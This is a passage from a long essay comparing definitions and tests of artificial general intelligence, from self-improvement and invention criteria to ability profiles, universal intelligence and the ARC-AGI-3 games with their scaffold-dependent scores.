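Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model had crossed any of these thresholds. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not explain how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from a model that is already superhuman at narrow tasks. It also notes that OpenAI's documentation for its model GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. Google DeepMind may judge its models partly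 by how much they have sped up its own research, which is sensible, but outsiders must then rely on the company's account. The companies also find the judgement difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

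### A chess program and a nurse

Suppose a chess program rewrites its own code for years without human help, and each version finds improvements that the previous one missed. The program improves itself recursively, but it still can't do ordinary tasks such as reading a menu. If any self-improvement were enough for AGI, this program would count as AGI, so the criterion is too permissive.

The definition could require the program to improve its general ability and not only its chess, but it would then rely on the very idea it was meant to define. It could instead require the machine to replace a whole AI laboratory, as Anthropic's wording does. That rules out the chess program, because researchers and engineers have to read, plan, argue and find faults in unfamiliar code. But it also turns the criterion into a job test that covers only those two occupations. It would still take an argument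 to show that a machine that succeeds in those two would succeed in the rest, perhaps because it could build whatever it lacked.

The criterion is also too strict. If general intelligence required the ability to redesign one's own mind, no person would have it. A nurse can run a ward, learn Portuguese and bring up children, but can't redesign a human brain. If learning from use counted as self-improvement, the nurse would meet the criterion, but so would the spam filter.

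Very few people do AI research, and nobody did in 1850, which counts against treating it as the fair human equivalent of a machine improving itself, even though people do build AI systems. The nurse could perhaps learn to do it, but in that case the ability to learn is what matters.

Whether a machine can improve itself also depends on its resources and permissions, as well as its intelligence. If two machines are identical but only one has a data centre and permission to change its own code, only that one can improve itself, though both are equally intelligent. A defender of this view could reasonably reply that the other machine would improve itself if it had the chance, and that this is enough. But self-improvement then becomes something to predict from a machine's other abilities, which is how Good treated it.

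## The view that AGI is a machine that can invent

A machine that did all of an AI laboratory's research would have to think of things that nobody had told it. Some people treat that ability, in any field, not only AI, as the mark of AGI. Others have doubted since before electronic computers existed that a machine could have it.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". By her standard, the engine could produce new results without originating anything, because people would have supplied the method. In the same note she worked out how it could calculate the Bernoulli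 numbers, a sequence that appears in many branches of mathematics, one after another without end. It would eventually have printed a number that nobody had ever seen.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought Lovelace was right to doubt that Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate anything, given the evidence she had. But he thought this evidence did not rule out a machine that could. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital computer. If any digital computer could originate something, the engine could too.

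Turing answered the claim that a machine can never do anything "really new" by asking who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or "the effect of following well-known general principles". His reply suggests that people might also fail Lovelace's standard if it were applied equally to them, though it doesn't show that machines can originate anything.

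Turing preferred another version of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer it from experience. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences, which makes working them out seem worthless.

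But surprise is weak evidence of originality, as another passage in the same paper shows. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. Nobody would call the program inventive just because its answers were unpredictable.

### The Lovelace Test

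Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues wanted a test that a machine could not pass merely by surprising people. In the blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds*, tra38 quotes their example of a robot on a car assembly line that attaches a spare tyre to the bumper because of a hardware fault or a programmer's bug. Some designers love the surprising result and see it as the beginnings of a new kind of car, but the robot has not originated a car.

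In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a stricter standard. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives three conditions for passing it:

1. The machine produces some output, such as a story.
2. It does so by a process that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
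3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

The third condition makes the builder the judge, and a builder is much harder to fool than the judges in a Turing test. Bringsjord and colleagues complained that the Turing test encourages trickery, since the people who build programs to pass it know that they have only fooled the judges. In a podcast interview that Mind Matters (2020) transcribed, Bringsjord said that a novel "of the right sort" would get his attention. He would then check that nobody had stored the novel in the machine beforehand, or passages of Proust that they hoped he hadn't read.

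However, the third condition depends as much on what the designers know as on what the machine does. Suppose two teams build identical story-writing programs, but only one team can trace every sentence to its cause, while the other doesn't understand why its program works. The same story would fail the test for the first team and pass it for the second. tra38 likewise objects that the test may measure human ignorance. Explaining how a work was made also doesn't make it less original. A tune would still be the composer's own even if a neuroscientist could trace every step that led to it.

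How hard the test is also depends on what counts as explaining. Riedl reports the criticism that no machine can pass, because anyone able to build one could explain its output given enough time. If the machine learns, its builder could work out what data would lead to that output. But if "explain" means tracing how a network arrived at a specific sentence, the developers of large language models usually can't do it, and nearly everything a chatbot writes would pass, including its mistakes. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which assesses GPT-6 Astra against tests researchers have proposed, gives no new result for the Lovelace Test and cites evidence from earlier GPT models.

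Riedl's version drops the third condition. A human evaluator names a type of work and a set of constraints, for example a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is that type of work and meets the constraints. A referee vetoes any request that would be unrealistic for an average person. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each time until the machine fails. The machine's score is the average number of challenges it passes per evaluator.

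This test is much easier to carry out, and what the builders know no longer matters. But the result need not be good, and there is no score at which a machine counts as intelligent. In 2014 no story-writing program could pass. Chatbots can now write the talking-cat story in seconds, and few people who want AGI to invent would be satisfied with that.

### New to the thinker or new to the world

What this view requires of a machine depends on what "new" means. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished psychologically creative ideas, which are new to the person who has them, from historically creative ideas, which nobody has had before. A girl who works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had a psychologically creative idea, but not a historically creative one, because other people knew this more than two thousand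 years ago.

Historical novelty depends on what everyone else has done. If someone found an ancient manuscript containing a proof that a modern mathematician had published as new, the proof would no longer be historically new, even though the mathematician had thought just as hard. Psychological novelty is therefore the better guide to what a mind can do. For Boden, creative work must also be surprising and valuable. The next Bernoulli number might be new to the world, but the method for finding it is routine. Riedl points out that nobody has a clear way to measure novelty, surprise or value.

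Boden also divided creativity into three kinds, according to how the idea comes about:

- **Combining** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- **Exploring** finds new possibilities within accepted rules. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, found strong moves that experts had not considered, all of them legal under the ordinary rules.
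- **Transforming** changes the rules themselves, so that people can think of things they could not have thought of before. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's rule about parallel lines and arrived at geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to have transformation in mind. He grants that machines play Go at championship level, but asks whether one could have invented the game. He also wants AGI to come up with scientific conjectures, not just prove existing ones. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even that proof would fall short of his standard, because people had posed the question.

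### The Einstein test

Hassabis has since proposed a test based on this idea. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces it to an interview he gave in Bangalore on 17 February 2026. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with something like general relativity on its own. Einstein completed that theory, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a later version, in which the training material stops before 1905 and the target is special relativity. It quotes Hassabis as saying that current systems "clearly can't" do it.

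The cut-off date determines how much help the machine gets. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew of a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not account for. Einstein already had the idea that a person in free fall does not feel gravity. He still needed four more years, and help with the mathematics from Marcel Grossmann, to complete general relativity. A machine that passed would, like Einstein, be building on what others had taught it.

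In Boden's terms, general relativity would be new to the machine but not to the world. This is a merit of the test, because the examiners would recognise the theory, whereas they might take years to decide whether a theory new to everyone was right. If they kept every later text out of the training data, the machine could not pass by remembering the answer.

Passing this test would still show less than Hassabis's remark suggests. A machine built for mathematical physics might derive general relativity but be unable to run a school, much as Deep Blue could only play chess. But Hassabis treats such a discovery as a sign of AGI only in a machine that also has broad abilities. According to Asia Business Daily, he faults today's systems for lacking "consistent generality" and sometimes failing at simple mathematics.

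Failure would also be ambiguous, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a large model, and a machine might fail because it had read too little. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, would probably reject that explanation. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people despite having read far less.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, used the same example in a 2025 TED talk transcribed by Coconote. He thought developers could get round the shortage of training data by generating more, but he did not understand how computers that all work from existing knowledge could "invent something completely new", as Einstein had. Schmidt evidently regards invention as a great unsolved problem in AI, yet he also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which doesn't require it. The paper compares machines with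 a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults never discover anything new to science.

### The artificial scientist

A single great discovery may owe something to luck, so AGI can also be defined by the ability to do science in general. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines it as a system that "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". This "artificial scientist" would decide what was worth investigating, then plan and perform the experiments. Bennett thinks it would need motives, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already had. For example, a machine that had found a fairly good drug would have to decide whether to produce it or keep testing compounds that might be better.

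The definition builds on Pei Wang's view that intelligence is adaptation with limited resources. Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. Adaptability includes how little data and energy a system needs, so a machine that had to see a million failed experiments before it learned from them would be a poor scientist. The comparison doesn't rank every pair of systems. If a machine can find new drugs but can't repair its equipment, and a human chemist can repair the equipment but can't find new drugs, neither is more adaptable.

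Bennett also argues that nobody can judge intelligence from software alone. Success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that runs it, and f₃ is the environment, including the people who decide whether it has succeeded. The same program can therefore get different results on different hardware or in a different environment. For example, a program might make important discoveries in chemistry when connected to a laboratory but be unable to discover anything without one.

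A scientist also needs a way to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. The traditional advice is to prefer the simplest, but Bennett prefers the least specific one that still does what is required. Someone who has opened three doors by turning the key clockwise could adopt the rule "turn the key clockwise with the right hand", but the less specific rule "turn the key clockwise" also works when the right hand is full. Bennett reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, this principle improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over a preference for simplicity. Binary arithmetic is very different from physics, so this result is at most a hint about how to build an artificial scientist.

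Bennett was too confident about the limits of existing methods. Bennett argues that models like GPT-4, which owe their abilities mainly to scale, "struggle with novelty and always will", because by definition there are few examples of anything novel. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, and AGI Society reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Bennett, who already described OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid, could reply that newer models are hybrids too, and that learning a game is much easier than founding a science.

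### What invention adds

The argument for requiring invention is that memory can help a machine pass most other tests. A machine that has read thousands of old law exams may pass a new one largely by remembering similar questions, but it can't remember a theory that nobody has written down. It could produce a new theory by recombining what it had read, as people do, and a recombination that explained Mercury's orbit, as general relativity did, would be a considerable achievement.

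Invention is also a large part of what people hope to gain from AGI. Machines that did the routine work of 1900 more cheaply would have given people plenty of ice and telegrams, but they would not have produced penicillin. Goertzel seems to have this difference between routine work and invention in mind when he tells Musser that GPT-6 Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

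But invention, like self-improvement, can be narrow. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists much new knowledge, but it can't do anything else. A definition based on invention therefore has to require breadth as well, as Hassabis and Bennett both do.

### A standard set by geniuses

The main objection is that hardly anyone could meet this standard. Nearly everyone alive in 1911, including nearly all physicists, would have failed the Einstein test, yet they had general intelligence.

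Turing illustrated the difference by comparing a mind to an atomic pile, in which one neutron sets off others. He thought that in most minds an idea leads, on average, to less than one further idea. If the average is 0.8, a single idea leads to about four more (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on) before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the ideas keep multiplying and may become a whole theory. Turing thought that only "a smallish proportion" of human minds were of this second kind, and asked whether anyone could make a machine that was. If he was right about people, most of them would not meet a definition of AGI that requires such a mind.

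Defenders of the criterion can reply that it concerns what the human species can do, not what the median person can do. Hassabis compares AGI with the abilities that humans possess, and Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else. On this view, his work shows what human brains can do, just as racehorses show how fast horses can run.

This is a good reason to include Einstein in an account of what human intelligence can achieve, but it doesn't justify making his achievement a condition of general intelligence. A definition of "horse" that required the speed of a racehorse would exclude most horses. The range of human ability also includes Mozart and Shakespeare, so no single person meets this standard, as with the jobs condition. A machine that met this standard would be close to what many people now call superintelligence.

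A lower standard would require only ideas that are new to the machine. Almost everyone meets this standard, including a plumber who improvises a repair for a leak he has never seen before and a child who makes up a game. It suits a machine "about as broad as a person" much better than the Einstein test does. But a machine that could produce such ideas across many kinds of unfamiliar problem would be hard to distinguish from one that could learn to solve them, and some researchers think AGI should always have meant the ability to learn.

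## The view that AGI is a set of mental abilities or an ability to learn

Some researchers define AGI by the ability that lets a machine solve unfamiliar problems, and treat doing jobs and making discoveries as signs of it. They disagree about what the ability is. Those who draw on psychology list mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, and check whether a machine has them all. Others think learning matters more than any list, because a machine that learned as well as a person could acquire whatever else it needed.

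### Ten abilities taken from intelligence testing

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and 31 other researchers require a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many kinds of test and working out which scores rise and fall together. People who are good at repeating a string of digits, for example, tend to be good at other tasks that involve holding something briefly in mind, so the theory groups these tasks under working memory. Hendrycks and his colleagues chose ten abilities and gave each a tenth of the total score:

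| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying several bags | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
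| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
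| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories. It also got none for accurate recall, because it often made things up. The website of *A Definition of AGI* gives no scores for later models, so GPT-5's 57% does not indicate how the much stronger models of late 2026 would score.

This method can find weaknesses that a job test would miss. *A Definition of AGI* describes "capability contortions", in which a machine uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. For example, a model that can take in a very long text can reread all the notes on a project at every step instead of remembering the project, so it might seem to have an excellent memory during a week's trial at an office. Hendrycks and his colleagues expect rereading to fail when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. A memory test could reveal this weakness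 in an afternoon, without an employer having to run a trial long enough to expose it.

### What an average hides

Combining the ten scores into one can hide a serious weakness. If a machine scores 100 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth, its average is 90, which looks close to AGI. But if the tenth ability is memory storage, the machine can't remember today what its user told it yesterday. The researchers give this example and recommend that testers publish all ten scores as well as the total.

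The geometric mean, which Chojecki's scale uses, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so this machine gets 0. But it exaggerates tiny improvements in very low scores. Raising the weak score from 0 to 1 raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 63, although the machine's memory is hardly any better. It would also score both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 0, which hides how much the models improved in two years.

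The choice of average affects how close a machine seems to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies. The definition requires 100%, which a machine can reach on either average only with full marks in everything. Hendrycks and his colleagues concede that a score of 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. Many graduates would score lower because they can't do calculus or keep to a musical beat.

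### Whether human tests suit machines

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because psychologists know which abilities go together in people. Hardly any adult, for example, can solve calculus problems but not remember a shopping list. Nobody has shown that the same abilities go together in machines, and GPT-5's scores suggest that they don't. Earlier researchers inferred too much from machines' skill at chess, and testing ten abilities reduces the risk of repeating that mistake but doesn't remove it.

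Hendrycks and his colleagues reply that they specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Testers can reword the questions or use better ones as they appear, which makes it harder for a company to train a model for the test. But different graders may then give the same machine different scores. *A Definition of AGI* leaves readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable, so it does not fully specify how to measure AGI. The researchers also chose to weight the abilities equally, so quick reactions count as much as reasoning, though they accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

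They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They also have separate names for two things that the three-part definition includes in AGI. "Recursive AI" can do all of AI research and development without people and produce markedly more advanced systems. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. If they are right, the three-part definition uses one name for several events that might be years apart.

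### Levels of AGI

In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's best-known proposal, "Levels of AGI", which replaces the single threshold with several levels. It rates how well a machine performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. The upper thresholds below follow the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

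| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
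| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A machine earns a general rating at a given level by reaching that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the best language models "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they placed the models at level 1 overall. These ratings are now out of date. Two years later, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the ten-ability test.

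The ladder helps sort out disagreements about whether AGI has arrived, because two people may agree about what a machine can do but have different levels in mind. Morris and colleagues match Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI to the Emerging level, and OpenAI's Charter to the Virtuoso level. The ladder also covers work that nobody pays for, which job tests leave out. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, and want testers to choose tasks that people value, even if the tasks are hard to score.

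Each percentile is measured among people who have the relevant skill. For example, a machine's written English is ranked against that of fluent writers, not the whole population. A machine at the 50th percentile in most skills would therefore be far more versatile than any individual, even though this level is called "Competent".

Morris and colleagues say that being able to do physical tasks makes a machine more general, but they don't require it for AGI, partly because most definitions concern non-physical tasks and partly because robotics was lagging behind. They do require metacognition, which includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.

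Morris and colleagues' levels do not come with a test. Judging whether a machine can do "most cognitive tasks" requires a list of tasks, and they call their own placements approximate until someone builds a standard benchmark. Their table also has only two columns for breadth, so a machine that can do 60% of cognitive tasks and one that can do 95% would both count as general. They present the levels as a common language for describing progress, and approximate placements may be enough for that purpose.

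### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind returned to measurement three years later. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the ten-ability definition, do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They propose ten faculties of their own. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

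Their procedure has three stages:

1. Give the machine many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers have not seen and results that an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of these people the machine beats on each faculty.

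The result is a profile with no overall score, which avoids the averaging problem. Burnell and colleagues say that a machine below the median person on any faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The faculties are related, so the real proportion would be higher, but still well below half. A machine could therefore miss this second standard and still be as well-rounded as most people.

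Burnell and colleagues do not include creativity among the faculties. They think that it may be a general feature of intelligent behaviour and that it is difficult to measure objectively, so they test abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking. This would not satisfy someone who wants AGI to invent, since a person can think very flexibly and never have an important idea.

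So far the framework is a plan for a test. The published profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also say that researchers still need to show how each faculty affects practical work. Until someone does, a good profile is weak evidence that a machine could do a particular job. They respond that tests of faculties and tests of practical work complement each other. If a machine fails as a receptionist, for example, a profile might show whether the cause was poor memory or poor social understanding.

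### Intelligence in every possible environment

All these lists take people as the model. In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a definition of intelligence that does not mention people at all. They called it universal intelligence, and summarised it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

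Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which may be a person, a program or anything else that observes and acts.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
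- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence, the weighted sum of its results everywhere.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more. Suppose one environment needs a 3-bit program and another a 10-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024, so doing well in the simpler one counts 128 times as much. Real environments need much longer programs, but the same rule applies.

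The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it can get a high score only by learning. A combine harvester or a chess program would score close to zero, because farming and chess are a tiny part of the sum. Universal intelligence therefore rules out the collection of narrow machines that is a problem for job tests, unless the collection can learn to handle environments that none of its machines was built for.

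Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because E contains infinitely many environments and K(μ) cannot be computed in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of these run for a very long time, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop. Researchers can instead test an agent on a sample of environments. AGI Society lists one such approach, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which uses automatically generated interactive environments and allows for agents that think at different speeds.

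The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of language can give a very low score even to the theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to be optimal. The formula also ignores how much computing power an agent needs, so one that needed a planet full of computers could get the same score as one that ran on a phone. It doesn't set a minimum score for AGI either.

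Defenders can reply that the formula is an ideal for practical tests to approximate, just as a perfectly straight line is useful in geometry though nobody can draw one. That is reasonable, but a regulator could not use the formula. Legg later co-wrote both of Google DeepMind's proposals, which measure machines against people.

### How efficiently a machine learns

François Chollet also puts learning at the centre, but limits it to the kinds of thing people can learn. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the argument of his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*: benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can buy skill with enough training data. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

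generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is the practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system's priors and experience have prepared it for. Suppose two machines start with the same knowledge and learn a new board game to the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after two million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent.

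The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds its definition of AGI on this idea. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a machine that can learn every skill people can learn, and just as efficiently. This standard can give the opposite result to a job test. A machine that had mastered every occupation of 2025 by practising each one millions of times would pass a job test for that year but fail Chollet's standard. A machine that could learn each job as quickly as a human trainee would be AGI to Chollet even if it could not yet do any of them and so failed the job test.

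Chollet's view fits how people ordinarily think of each other, since a school-leaver who has never had a job is still generally intelligent. It also avoids the problem that lists of jobs go out of date, because a machine that learns like a person can learn the new jobs. But nobody can test a machine on every skill that people can learn, any more than on every job, so a tester again has to work from a sample.

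### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation's sample is a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, which was meant to stop machines from passing by memory. But models can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, and the foundation suspects that developers' models had done so, whether by design or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although it had not been given that numbering.

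ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the aim. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

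The designers tried to ensure that only learning would help. They allowed only ideas they consider basic to human thought, such as solid objects, simple geometry, gravity, and things that pursue goals. They excluded words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". In one check, a program pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, and it was not supposed to solve any level after the first. They also checked whether a single program that solved two games could be less than about half as long as two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

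The score depends on how many actions a player needs, as well as whether the player wins. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A machine gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. Blind trial and error scores badly because it takes many actions. The amount of computing a machine does has no effect on its score, so the test measures how much experience the machine needs.

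The average person scores well below full marks. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game is solvable by people, not that each person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

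Scores on the games rose very quickly, but they depended heavily on the scaffold. The foundation's standard scaffold gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. An adapted scaffold, which the foundation calls a "provider adapter", also keeps the model's private reasoning between steps and summarises long histories so that the model can still use them.

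| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | Not tested |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games only |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard scaffold.

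OpenAI explained the effect of the scaffold in July. The company had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. It found that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it grew beyond 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

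GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect more strongly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted scaffold with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard scaffold. The best run on the adapted scaffold also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% come from different scaffolds, although many people compared them, as TNW admits it did. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large improvement. Older models could also score much higher than their official results with a different scaffold. Zeng and colleagues built one that made a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and use it to plan. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from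 13.33% to 95.35%. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own scaffold, against an official score of 30.16%. However, developers can study the public games while they build a scaffold, but not the hidden games on which ARC Prize tested Astra.

### Which scaffold is fairer

ARC Prize defended the standard scaffold in July, arguing that companies' models should compete on equal terms, according to The Decoder. It now reports both scores but still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard scaffold.

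The adapted scaffold seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also play badly, but nobody would conclude that they were bad at learning. The standard scaffold is better for comparing one company's model with another's.

The two psychological approaches differ on this kind of help. Hendrycks and his colleagues would probably regard summaries that stand in for memory as another contortion that hides a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because companies rarely disclose how the parts work and the parts may not be separable. They admit that, oddly, a model then becomes more intelligent when someone gives it a better scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a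 calculator. To address this, they would give the human participants the same tools.

It also matters who built the scaffold. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the ARC Prize contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics card. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and Frieder credits the score to many such design choices rather than to any single one. If engineers had to design a new scaffold for every kind of task, part of the ability to learn would be theirs. This objection is weaker against Astra's adapted scaffold because OpenAI already used the same two features in its ordinary products.

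### What a full score shows

ARC Prize said at the launch in March, before any machine had come close to passing, that a full score would not prove a machine was AGI. It was therefore not changing its standard when it wrote of Astra in September that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

ARC Prize also acknowledged that it had wrongly expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games the machines won. Running on the adapted scaffold, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. By ARC Prize's own measure, then, Astra learns these games more efficiently than people do, which is strong evidence against the view that such models can only repeat their training data.

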